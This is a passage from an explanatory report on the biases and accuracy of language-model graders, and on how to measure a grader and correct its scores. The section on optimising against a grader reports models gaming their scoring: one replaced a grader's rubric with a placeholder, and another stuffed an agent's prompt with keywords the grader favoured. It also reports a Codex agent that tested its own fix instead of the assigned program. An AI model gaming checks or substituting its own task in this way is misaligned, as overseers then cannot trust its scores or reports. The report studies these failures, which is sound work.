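A separate grader then reads the issue, the patch and the criteria, and marks each criterion 1 if the patch meets it and 0 if it doesn't. It does not run the code. The score is the sum of the weights of the criteria that the patch meets, divided by the sum of all the weights:

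S = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i and sᵢ is its mark.

Suppose a program crashes when it opens an empty data file, and an agent writes five criteria for the fix:

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The program no longer crashes on an empty file | 3 | Yes |
| It returns an empty table with the correct column names | 3 | No |
| Files with data in them load as before | 2 | Yes |
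| The patch makes no unrelated changes | 1 | Yes |
| The documentation mentions the new behaviour | 1 | No |

The patch scores (3 + 2 + 1) / (3 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 1) = 6/10, or 0.6. A test suite that checks the column names might return only "fail". The marks for each criterion show what is missing, but the total can mislead. A patch that met every criterion except the first would score 0.7, although the program would still crash. An evaluator who considers a criterion essential has to make it a condition for passing, because a patch can fail a heavily weighted criterion and still score well.

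Raghavendra and colleagues tested the method on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Two models each wrote 16 patches per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rubrics, and GPT-5 did the grading. The table shows how often the selected patch passed the benchmark's tests:

| Method of selection | Patches by Qwen3-32B | Patches by Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
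| Similarity to an agent's own patch | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| Grader that scores the patch without a rubric | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect selection | 51.4% | 65.6% |

With 500 tasks, each percentage has a standard error of about 2 points, so the rubric's lead of 3.5 to 4 points over the plain grader is modest, though it appeared with both models. Writing a rubric cost about 25 cents, and grading a patch with it cost a third of a cent. When GPT-5 marked 100 of the criteria five times each, its mark changed on only two.

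Some patches passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. In one case, matplotlib, a plotting library, crashed when someone saved a figure containing a small inset plot. The patch stopped the crash and passed the tests by giving the inset a size of zero, but matplotlib then ignored the inset when it laid out the saved figure. The rubric required the inset to keep its position and size, so the patch lost marks for a real fault. However, two of the rubric's criteria were too strict. They required the patch to set the variable `self.figure` before a certain call, so a patch that obtained the missing object in another way could fix the crash and still fail both.

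Raghavendra and colleagues examined a sample of 100 tasks to learn how common each kind of objection was. Where a patch had passed the tests but scored below 0.7, 54% of the rubric's objections were useful, most often because the patch missed the root cause or an edge case. The other 46% were not useful because they demanded one particular fix, repeated another criterion or contradicted the issue. The language model GPT-5 classified the objections, with access to the reference solution and the tests. Because GPT-5 had also marked the criteria, the 54% figure needs a check by people who know the code.

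The projects' own human-written patches also lost marks, averaging only 0.82 under Claude Sonnet 4.5's rubrics, partly because the file-change criteria were too specific about where to edit. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, tried to correct this by telling the agent to write only criteria that any correct patch could meet, and to give additions such as changelog entries the lowest weight. They also hid the weights from the grader so that a criterion's importance would not influence its mark. Patches that resembled the reference solution still scored higher, even among patches that passed the tests.

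Gerek and colleagues checked their scores against test results from fifteen systems. They interpret a score of 0.8 as an estimate that a patch meets 80% of the task's requirements, weighted by importance. It does not mean that the patch has an 80% chance of passing the tests, or necessarily that the work is 80% done. Scores from different rubrics aren't directly comparable, because each rubric samples the requirements differently.

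### Explicit criteria and human agreement

A grader has no clear target if people disagree about which output is better. Saad-Falcon, Vivek and colleagues (2024), in *LMUnit*, tested whether explicit criteria reduce this disagreement. Fifteen experienced annotators chose between responses to 20 queries. One group had no guidance, and its agreement was barely above chance, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.04 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). For another group, trained annotators had written specific questions for each query, which the group answered about each response before choosing. Its kappa was 0.52. A group with a general five-point description of quality came in between.

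The difference is large, but the experiment was small, and later evidence is mixed. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), three annotators marked checklist items as passed or failed and reached a kappa of 0.62. That level is similar, but the study had no group without a checklist. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), by contrast, human raters agreed more on the overall quality of student responses than on single criteria, and only 5 of 31 economics criteria reached even a tentatively acceptable level of agreement. Splitting a judgment into criteria doesn't help if the criteria are as vague as the overall judgment. Those in *LMUnit* may have been easier to apply because they were specific to each query.

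Clearer rubric wording can also make graders agree more without making them more accurate. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, identified the criteria on which five model graders disagreed most and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite those criteria. On a set of news summaries, the graders then agreed more with each other, but no more with human experts. On medical conversations and general dialogue, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. An evaluator who rewrites a rubric therefore needs some human marks to check whether the new version is better.

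Adding examples to a rubric can help a grader more than rewording it. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) varied how they gave GPT-4o a rubric for student essays. When it graded the organisation of one set of essays, its agreement with human rankings was 0.45 with all the criteria marked in one call, 0.50 with a separate call for each criterion, and 0.54 with background information and three sample essays added. Llama 3.1 also did better with separate calls, but the additions made it slightly worse.

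The quality of the criteria matters most, and models cannot yet write them reliably. Saad-Falcon and colleagues compared their grader's choices with human preferences on a standard benchmark. Eight general criteria gave 91.0% accuracy, while eight criteria that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote for each query gave 81.8%. The single question "Is the response helpful?" gave 91.6%, so splitting the judgment into criteria helped only after they also fitted the weights to human preferences.

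*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap with newer models. It contains 1,147 pairs of responses that are hard to judge, often because the worse one is longer or looks more polished. GPT-5.1 chose the better response 51.5% of the time without a rubric, 54.6% with one it wrote itself, and 82.9% with one written by people. In one pair, the user had asked for Java code to convert every possible SQL database query into the format of another database, MongoDB. The human rubric required the response to admit that covering every case is unrealistic. The model took the request at face value and wrote a rubric that required particular programming libraries, so the grader rejected the honest response and accepted the one that falsely claimed to be complete.

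Human-written criteria did not remove all the errors. Some graders detected that a response failed an essential requirement but chose it anyway, because its explanation was better or it met more of the other criteria.

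## Systematic errors that graders make

Some of a grader's errors are random and largely cancel over many outputs. Others are systematic, such as favouring longer answers or the grader's own, and grading more outputs won't average them out. Asking the same grader again won't reveal them either. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 graders from nine providers. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, almost always gave the same verdict when they repeated a comparison, yet both clearly favoured answers in one position over the other.

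### Answer order

When a grader compares two outputs, its choice can depend on the order in which it reads them. The usual check is to run each comparison twice, with the outputs swapped the second time. The better output is the same both times, so if the verdict changes, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong. This check doesn't require any human marks.

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four graders compare pairs of summaries of 200 news articles. The summaries in each pair were about equally long and very similar in content, and the graders had to name a winner. Swapping the order of the summaries reversed the choice in 24% of pairs for the most consistent grader, GPT-OSS-120b, and in up to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. In seven of eight combinations of grader and prompt layout, the grader tended to favour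 the summary next to the article, which was the first summary if the article came before them and the second if it came after.

Zarei and colleagues suggest that graders fall back on position when they detect little difference in quality. Their evidence is indirect. The pairs with reversed verdicts were barely more alike than the others, but nearly all the pairs were close.

The size of the bias also varies with the material. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that the first position's share of wins differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4.1 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. *BayesJudge* (2026) found a much stronger bias in Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of summaries. The model's verdict changed with the order in 908 comparisons. It chose the summary shown second both times in 794 of them, and the one shown first both times in only one.

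The two measures aren't equivalent, because a grader that often reverses its choice can still have a departure near zero if its reversals favour each position equally often. But the contrast is large enough that evaluators should measure a grader's order bias with their own prompt and outputs rather than take it from a published table.

The simplest remedy is to grade each pair of responses in both orders and count a split decision as a tie. This doubles the number of calls and can discard a lot of information. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), which used older open models, found that 55.4% of verdicts reversed when the order changed. A grader choosing at random would reverse only half, so position influenced the verdicts more than the rest of the prompt did. Counting all these pairs as ties removes the order effect but also discards any real preference the grader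 had.

Zarei and colleagues let the graders answer "equal" and had them reflect on each criterion before choosing. Together, the two changes cut order-dependent verdicts by 44–65% in all eight combinations.

Grading one output at a time still leaves some order effects, because a rubric has an order too. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared rankings from a rubric in a fixed order with rankings from a balanced mix of orders. Even for the least biased grader, the top-ranked answer changed in 21–38% of cases. Randomly shuffling the rubric for each call is an easy precaution.

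### Length, style and labels

A longer answer can look more thorough, and often it is, so preferring length is not always an error. In Zarei and colleagues' first drafts, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a consistent winner, although winners averaged only 13 or 14 words longer than losers. When they had each model revise its summary until a word counter confirmed that it was within 10% of a target length, the longer summary won 57%. Some of the original preference may have been justified, since the longer drafts had room for more facts.

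Norman and colleagues found almost no length effect on MT-Bench. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 of their graders, whereas it averaged about 0.25 for Zarei and colleagues' graders on the uncontrolled drafts. Newer graders can't explain the whole difference, because both studies used GPT-4o-mini as a grader. Perhaps length matters more when two answers are otherwise similar, as with summaries of the same article. An evaluator who can set a length limit and enforce it with a program doesn't need to settle this question.

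Tidy presentation can also hide serious faults. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a grader that rated code from 1 to 5. One library contained production passwords and silently discarded every error, but the grader gave it a 4 and praised its error handling as defensive. The grader also gave a 4 for robustness to code for a service that never released the memory it used, which a human expert rated 1. The grader had found the library's faulty error handling but described it as a strength, so an instruction to read more carefully would not have helped.

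Claims about an answer can influence a grader even if the answer itself stays the same. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this on CodeJudgeBench, whose 5,352 pairs each contain a correct and an incorrect response to a programming task, labelled by running tests or checking against a known output. They added a note to the prompt that called the first response "a refined revision" and the second an unrefined draft. The grader was Qwen3-4B, a small model. The table shows its accuracy on code repair:

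| | Correct response first | Correct response second |
|---|---|---|
| No note | 74.4% | 79.8% |
| Note calling the first response refined | 84.0% | 67.5% |

An evaluator who tried only the first arrangement would conclude that the note had improved the grader. Other notes had the opposite effect. When a note said the first response was longer and more detailed, the grader chose it less often. Notes also affected a larger GPT grader, whose accuracy in judging tests fell from 77.5% to 62.5% after a note about attractive formatting and trivia. Evaluators should therefore remove model names, version labels and praise from the material they give a grader, unless those are part of what it has to assess.

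### A grader's own answers

Graders often choose their own answers over other models' answers. This alone does not show bias, because a strong model's answers may be better.

Awuni and colleagues separated the two explanations by comparing different graders on the same model's answers. They used four families of open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi), and no model graded its own answers, so a grader from the same family was always a different model from the one that wrote them. Qwen's answers were the best of the four and Yi's the worst, so a simpler method, which compares a grader's support for its own family with its support for the other families, made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi almost unbiased. With the answers held fixed, the Yi grader gave Yi's answers 49.7% of the available support, while the other graders gave them 42.1%. Graders from all four families favored their own family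 in this way, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

One likely mechanism is familiarity. The graders assigned about twice the probability per token (a word or part of a word) to text from their own model family as to text from other families. Controlling for this probability shrank the family effect by 61%, but this correlation does not prove that familiarity caused the preference.

Another explanation is that the grader can't tell which answer is right. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) took questions on which the grader's own answer was worse than a competitor's, replaced the grader's answer with an equally bad one from a third model, and ran the comparison again. On one set of general requests, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own worse answer a 37.6% chance of being better and another model's worse answer about 33%. Only the 4.9-point difference can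 count as self-preference. When they reran four earlier studies with this test, about half of the reported effects lost statistical significance.

The remaining bias also affects capable graders. On the same requests, Roytburg and colleagues found no surplus for Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters, but a surplus of 11.9 points for the 32-billion-parameter model. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared answers of roughly equal quality from 20 models and also found that more capable models were often no less biased. However, two other language models decided which answers were equally good, so their preferences affect the result.

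Graders can favor their own outputs even when the criteria are objective. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) turned each hidden test of a coding benchmark into a criterion and had graders predict, without running the code, whether a program would pass. When a program failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to mark it as passing if GPT-5 had written the program as it was if an unrelated model had. Such errors were rare, though, and 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, GPT-5 rated itself about 4 points higher than a panel of graders did, and the largest distortion for any grader was about 10 points. Either difference could change the ranking of closely matched models.

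Not every evaluation shows the bias. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong sign that its graders favoured models from their own families. Some graders in Pombal and colleagues' study even rated their own medical answers too harshly.

Where the bias occurs, it is much stronger when graders compare answers directly than when they mark criteria. A majority vote of graders from five model families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. Pombal and colleagues found that most of the improvement came from including accurate graders, and less from the variety of families. Yang and colleagues reduced the bias by 31.5% on average by having graders compare answers on separate qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, instead of giving one overall judgment. The simplest precaution is to choose a grader from a family that isn't being evaluated, if a suitable model is available.

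### Questions the grader cannot answer

A grader without a reference answer must either solve the problem or find a fault in the answer it is marking. If it can do neither, it has only weaker evidence, such as how confident or familiar the answer sounds. As a result, a grader that failed a question in Roytburg and colleagues' experiment often accepted a wrong answer from another source almost as readily as its own.

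The effect is easy to miss on questions of preference. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.3 70B agreed with people on 84.1% of MT-Bench comparisons and Claude Opus 4.6 on 84.8%. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, Llama scored 66.4% and Claude 95.6%.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have an advantage here because they can attempt the solution or trace the program first. On CodeJudgeBench, they judged code better than models that answer directly. The small Qwen3-4B in Zhao and colleagues' study chose the correct program in over 90% of the easy pairs, but in only 40–52% of the hard ones, where guessing would give 50%. (The benchmark defines difficulty by how many strong graders fail, so some decline is built in.)

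But more reasoning does not remove the other biases. Pombal and colleagues found that it did not reduce self-preference in grading instruction-following. Two of the reasoning models in Norman and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, had order biases of 8.3 and 9.4 points.

A grader with a reference answer doesn't have to solve the problem itself, which is why references helped so much in Chandak and colleagues' experiment. But if the reference is wrong, the grade can be wrong too. In one of Wahi's systems, a faulty import step reversed some of the human labels. When an agent correctly reported that a contract lacked required tax clauses, the grader marked the finding as wrong because the contract was mislabeled as compliant.

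A reference can also make a grader too rigid. In another of Wahi's cases, an agent and the human reviewer agreed that a clause didn't belong in a contract but gave different valid reasons. The grader failed the agent for not using the expected phrase. When more than one answer or explanation is acceptable, the instructions should allow for that and specify what every acceptable one must contain.

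### Rejecting correct code

The proof graders in Ma and colleagues' experiment gave bad work too much credit. Graders of code often make the opposite mistake.

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (March 2026), Jin and Chen gave five models short programs and asked whether each one met a written requirement. The models could not run tests. The programs came from HumanEval, MBPP (another collection of basic Python problems) and QuixBugs (classic algorithms with planted bugs), and each task had a correct and a buggy version. The shortest of the three prompts asked only for yes or no, the second also asked for an explanation, and the third asked for a verdict, then an explanation and a corrected program if the verdict was no.

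Longer prompts mostly made graders stricter instead of more accurate. GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct programs on HumanEval with the shortest prompt and 73.2% with the fullest. On MBPP, its false rejections rose from 35.9% to 87.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's false rejections on HumanEval rose less, from 26.2% to 36.0%, while its false acceptances fell from 2.4% to 0.6%. One exception was Mistral Small, which rejected fewer correct programs and accepted more buggy ones on HumanEval when it had to explain its verdicts.

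The fullest prompt puts the verdict before the explanation, so a model that answers directly gives its verdict before writing any reasoning that could change it. The prompt's wording probably also makes rejection more likely, since it gives long instructions for what to do after a "no" and none for a "yes". Jin and Chen also sorted the reasons given in 4,190 false rejections. In 48.2%, the stated reason was a logic error, often without an input that would expose it. In another 14.1%, it was a requirement that the task did not contain. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

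In November, *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the study with six newer models, mostly small and fast ones, after first checking the programs. The released MBPP tests defined their checks but never ran them, so any program that loaded passed, including 252 buggy ones. The 533 MBPP pairs also covered only 91 different requirements, so one wrong label could count against a grader several times.

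Farrag removed programs whose labels failed stronger tests and added Java versions of the HumanEval tasks. Later checks found real defects in 79 more programs that had passed this audit as correct. Many of them had come to light because a grader rejected them. The table shows how the average rate of false rejection depended on the models and labels:

| Models and labels | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
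|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's six models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag's six models, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag's six models, after the later checks | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The effect is still present but much smaller in percentage points. On the audited labels, all six models rejected more correct programs with the fullest prompt, by an average of 5.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 6.7). After the later checks, the average increase was 2.2 points. Those checks focused on programs that graders had rejected, so undiscovered defects among the accepted ones could make the last row slightly too low. The relative increase is about as large as before, roughly 40–60%. Newer models probably explain much of the fall in the overall rate, but the settings and system prompts also changed, so the comparison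 can't isolate the models' contribution.

Stronger models rejected fewer correct programs. With the fullest prompt and audited labels, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of them, while Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6%. Asking for explanations and fixes raised Opus's rejection rate by only 1.9 percentage points.

Letting a grader run code does not eliminate its errors. Farrag gave OpenAI's Codex agent permission to run the HumanEval programs, and it accepted no buggy ones but rejected 18.2% of those labelled correct. In 168 of the 171 runs in which it used commands, it replaced the program with its own fix and ran only that, so it never tested the program it had been asked to assess.

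Differences between graders can be larger than the effect of the prompt. In RTLReview-Bench, a 2026 study cited by Farrag, twelve current models reviewed matched pairs of correct and buggy circuit designs written in Verilog, a hardware description language. Simulation confirmed which designs were correct. The models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs, while all but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy ones. An evaluator who tested these graders only on buggy designs would find most of them nearly equal.

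Even a low rate of false rejection matters when most code is correct. Suppose a team submits 100 programs, of which 10 are buggy. At Farrag's lowest rates, a grader using the fullest prompt would reject about 10 buggy programs and 5 correct ones, so a third of its rejections would be wrong. With the shortest prompt, it would reject about two fewer correct programs.

In return, the team would get about nine fixes that pass the tests. That may be worthwhile for a developer who reads the explanations, but an evaluator who only needs a score should ask for the verdict alone. Anyone who wants fixes should test them before use, because 17.5% of the proposed fixes to programs labelled correct failed the tests or did not run.

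### Optimising against a grader

A small bias matters more when a system keeps changing in search of a higher score. Wahi's field report from September 2026 describes several months of running such systems on contracts, legal compliance and code quality. In these systems, one model rewrites a prompt. A grader or an error measure then scores the results, and the software keeps the version that scores best. The search can therefore exploit any fault in the scoring, even one nobody knew about.

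In one case, the system was adjusting the code-quality grader to bring its ratings closer to expert ratings. The grader's ratings differed from the experts' by an average of 0.96 points on a five-point scale. The optimising model replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. Without criteria, the grader produced text that contained no ratings, and the software filled in a 3 for each missing one. Because the average expert rating was close to 3, the error fell to 0.92, and the software promoted the version with no rubric. A person discovered this later by reading the prompt.

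Another system was improving an agent that flagged faulty contract clauses and explained the faults. The optimising model detected that the grader favoured certain keywords, and it rewrote the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with a set passage full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent got no better at finding faulty clauses.

A grader tuned on a small sample can agree with human ratings less often on other examples. Wahi's team adjusted the code-quality grader on 15 code directories until it matched the human rating exactly for 80% of them. On the full set of 54, the same prompt matched only 51.9%. If the full set included the original 15, agreement on the other 39 was about 41%.

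Four rounds of tighter definitions and extra rules in the rubric left agreement between 42.6% and 46.3%, no better than the 46.3% at the start. Agreement rose to 51.9% when the grader had to give its reasons before its rating instead of after. When the rating comes first, the reasons can only justify a number already chosen. The change is easy to copy, but it produced agreement on only five more directories out of 54, so it needs testing elsewhere.

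These results come from one author's account of systems that outsiders cannot inspect. All the models belonged to one family, most of the test sets had fewer than 20 cases, and Wahi ran each measurement once. Only 15 of the 54 directories had human ratings, though one passage gives the size of the tuning set as 10. A model tuned to imitate the human ratings supplied the other 39, so part of the gap between 80% and 51.9% may come from differences between the human and model ratings. The report provides good evidence that these failures happen but little evidence of how often they do.

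Wahi's remedy is to let simple programs overrule the grader. The programs reject any change that breaks the output format or exceeds a limit on edits, and a change that passes stays only if the measured results do not get worse. In about 50 rounds, such checks blocked or reversed 13 changes. A grading model that read each proposed change had approved six of the 13, and one had lowered a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

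## Measuring a grader's accuracy and correcting the score

A grader's biases depend so much on the model, the prompt and the material that published error rates are a poor guide to any particular evaluation. The evaluator has to measure the biases by comparing the grader's verdicts with human labels on a sample of the outputs, and can then use the same labels to correct the reported score.

### Labelling a sample

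The first step is to keep the grader's model version, prompt and supporting material the same, because changing any of them can change its error rates. Error rates can also change with the task. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 graders on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench.

The evaluator then draws a random sample of outputs from each model under evaluation, and people who know the subject label each output good or bad. These labelers need to use the same definition of "good" as the grader. They shouldn't see the grader's verdicts or know which model wrote an output, since either could influence them. The sample should also exclude outputs that the evaluator used to tune the grader's prompt. Wahi's code-quality grader, for example, matched human ratings far more often on its tuning set than on other outputs.

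The evaluator can then estimate sensitivity from the good outputs and specificity from the bad ones, but small samples leave both estimates uncertain. If people label 50 outputs as bad and the grader rejects 40 of them, its estimated specificity is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 67% to 89%. If a tenth of the outputs are bad, people need to label about 500 to find those 50. Labelling extra outputs that the grader rejected would find bad ones faster, but it makes specificity look too high unless the evaluator weights the sample to correct for how the outputs were selected.

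The evaluator should also run the grader several times on the same outputs. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found in *Rating Roulette* that graders' scores often changed between runs with identical settings, in the worst case almost arbitrarily. One cause is temperature, a setting that controls the randomness in a model's choice of words. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which graders repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% at temperature 1. If a model writes the rubric, the repeat runs should include having it write the rubric again, because a new rubric can also change the score.

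Google recommends the same check in its guidance on auditing graders, which Lagonsin (2026) reported in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*. Google treats large swings between runs as a sign that the rubric is too ambiguous, but small swings don't rule out systematic errors.

### Raw agreement, kappa and AUROC

Raw agreement is the share of outputs on which the grader's verdict matches the human label. In the earlier example, the grader accepted 36 of 40 good outputs and rejected 45 of 60 bad ones, so raw agreement is 81%.

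Some of that agreement would happen by chance. The grader accepts 51% of the outputs and people accept 40%, so if their verdicts were unrelated, they would both accept 0.51 × 0.40 = 20.4% and both reject 0.49 × 0.60 = 29.4%, for a total of 49.8%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the grader covers:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

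Here it is (0.81 − 0.498) / (1 − 0.498), or 0.62.

The correction matters most when nearly all the outputs are good. The table compares two graders on 95 good outputs and 5 bad ones:

| | Grader that accepts everything | Grader that makes some errors of both kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Good outputs accepted | 95 of 95 | 85 of 95 |
| Bad outputs rejected | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Raw agreement | 95% | 89% |
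| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.38 |

The first grader is useless, but its raw agreement is higher. Google's guidance recommends chance-corrected measures because a lenient grader looks accurate on a test set with few bad items.

Even without such an imbalance, high agreement doesn't guarantee an accurate score. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that a grader with 90% agreement can overstate or understate a model's score by up to 10 points. Without further assumptions, the grader is therefore certain to rank two models correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 20 points.

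Kappa depends on the mix of good and bad outputs in the test set. The grader with a kappa of 0.62 would have a kappa of only 0.36 on a set where 95% of the outputs are good, even if its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. This makes kappas from different test sets hard to compare. Sensitivity and specificity don't depend on the mix in this way.

Agreement scores also depend on how they are calculated. Norman and colleagues report that a grader with 85% raw agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of only about 0.48, and they attribute the gap to chance agreement. But with two equally common verdicts, correcting 85% agreement for chance would give a kappa of 0.70. Their raw figure excludes comparisons that people called a tie, and kappa presumably includes them, which would explain much of the remaining drop to 0.48.

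AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is for graders that return a score instead of a verdict. It is the probability that a randomly chosen good output scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, counting a tie as half. Suppose three good outputs score 9, 7 and 4, and two bad ones score 7 and 2. Of the six possible pairs, the good output scores higher in four, ties in one and scores lower in one, so the AUROC is 4.5/6 = 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC doesn't depend on the pass mark, so it can't show whether the pass mark is sensible. A grader that gives every good output a 10 and every bad one a 9 has a perfect AUROC, but with a pass mark of 8 it accepts everything.

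### Accuracy on different kinds of error

A grader's average accuracy over all bad outputs can hide a type of error that it usually misses. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) measured seven graders under eight conditions. Four conditions each cover one type of error in the worse answer: an invented fact, reversed logic, an overclaim or a missing qualification. Three test whether the grader still picks the better answer when the style, length or order changes, and one checks whether the grader's stated reason supports its verdict.

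To control the errors, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o expand correct answers to exam-style questions into short explanations, then write a version of each with one deliberate error. Most graders scored above 90% on most conditions across the full set of 2,092 pairs. They differed more on 245 harder pairs, each of which at least one grader had misjudged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall accuracy on these harder pairs, 89.7%, but it chose correctly only 59.2% of the time when the worse answer left out a necessary qualification (guessing would give 50%). Claude Haiku 4.5 had an overall accuracy of 80.5% but scored 11.3 points higher than Sonnet on those omissions.

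Selecting pairs that graders had failed could produce misleading patterns, so Li and colleagues also built 139 hard pairs without using the graders' errors. The two graders most sensitive to omissions were again among the three worst overall. The graders' ranking on omissions is less certain than their general weakness, because all seven were within 14.1 points of each other on the 245 pairs. The graders were models from 2024 and 2025, so their individual figures are out of date.

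An evaluator can get similar information by asking the labellers to note what is wrong with each bad output and computing the grader's specificity for each kind of fault. If a grader of medical advice reliably catches invented facts but misses omitted warnings, the evaluator needs to add a separate check for the warnings.

### When experts disagree

All these measures need a human label to compare with, and experts don't always agree on one. The usual solution is to take the median or majority vote of their ratings. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows how combining ratings this way can make a grader look better than people.

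They reanalysed three sets of human ratings: 1,163 code summaries with three raters each, 400 commit messages (a developer's notes on a code change) with six raters each, and 124 pieces of Java code that nine students had rated for readability. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but allows several raters and gives partial credit when their ratings on a scale are close.

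Earlier studies compared two numbers: the grader's agreement with the median rating, and people's agreement with each other. That is unfair to the people, because a median smooths out individual quirks and is easier to agree with than one person's rating. He and colleagues therefore took out each rater in turn and compared that person with the median of the others. In the table, "contested" items are those on which the raters differed most:

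| Material and grader | Grader with the median | People with each other | One person with the median of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability, all items (Mistral Large) | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Contested commit messages, how well they explain the reason for a change (GPT-4) | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Contested Java summaries, adequacy of content (GPT-4-turbo) | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

In a fair comparison, the grader does worse than people on readability, though not by a statistically significant margin. It appears to beat them only when the comparison is unfair. On the contested commit messages, its lead shrinks from 0.23 to 0.06, which is not statistically significant.

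On the contested summaries, the grader still leads in the fairer comparison, but the lead has another explanation. All three people rated each of these 23 summaries differently, so agreement among them is bound to be very low, while selecting summaries this way doesn't lower the grader's agreement. To test this, He and colleagues put one of the human raters in the grader's place and let the other two define which summaries were contested. The human "grader" then led by 0.48, while GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 on the same summaries.

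Over all items, three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, still agreed with the median significantly less than a held-out person did, on every criterion in all three sets. Some of this difference may come from how the models use the rating scale, since alpha treats being consistently one point stricter than people as disagreement. The models also used prompts from the original studies, which nobody had tuned for them.

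The right response to disagreement among experts depends on its cause. If one expert missed a bug that another found, they can discuss it and correct the label. If they interpreted a criterion differently, the evaluator needs to rewrite the definition and have the outputs relabeled. Experts may also understand a criterion such as readability in the same way and still disagree, in which case no single label is correct. The evaluator can then report the grader's agreement with the experts separately for unanimous and contested outputs, alongside a held-out expert's agreement with the others on the same outputs. This requires at least four experts per output, because with three, the held-out expert is compared with the median of only two.

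A corrected pass rate still requires a yes-or-no label for each output, so the evaluator should choose a rule for assigning labels, such as the majority vote of three experts, before seeing the grader's verdicts. If a stricter rule changes the corrected score a lot, the evaluator should report both scores. METR instead accounted for its maintainers' inconsistency by dividing the models' merge rates by the maintainers' acceptance rate for human patches.

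### Correcting the score

A grader's acceptances include good outputs that it rightly accepted and bad ones that it wrongly accepted. If the true share of good outputs is θ, then

observed rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Collecting the terms that contain θ gives

observed rate = θ × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity),

and solving for θ gives the correction:

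θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and epidemiologists have used it since then to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to graders.

Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, and it accepts 60% of model A's outputs and 50% of model B's. The corrected rate for A is (0.60 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.40/0.70, or 57%. For B it is 0.30/0.70, or 43%. The corrected gap between the models is therefore 14 points, compared with 10 in the raw scores.

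The formula can also return impossible values. If the grader accepted only 15% of a third model's outputs, the corrected rate would be −7%, because a grader with a specificity of 0.80 should accept 20% of outputs even if all of them are bad. Either the acceptance rate in the sample was low by chance, or the grader's specificity on that model's outputs is higher than 0.80.

### Separate error rates for each model

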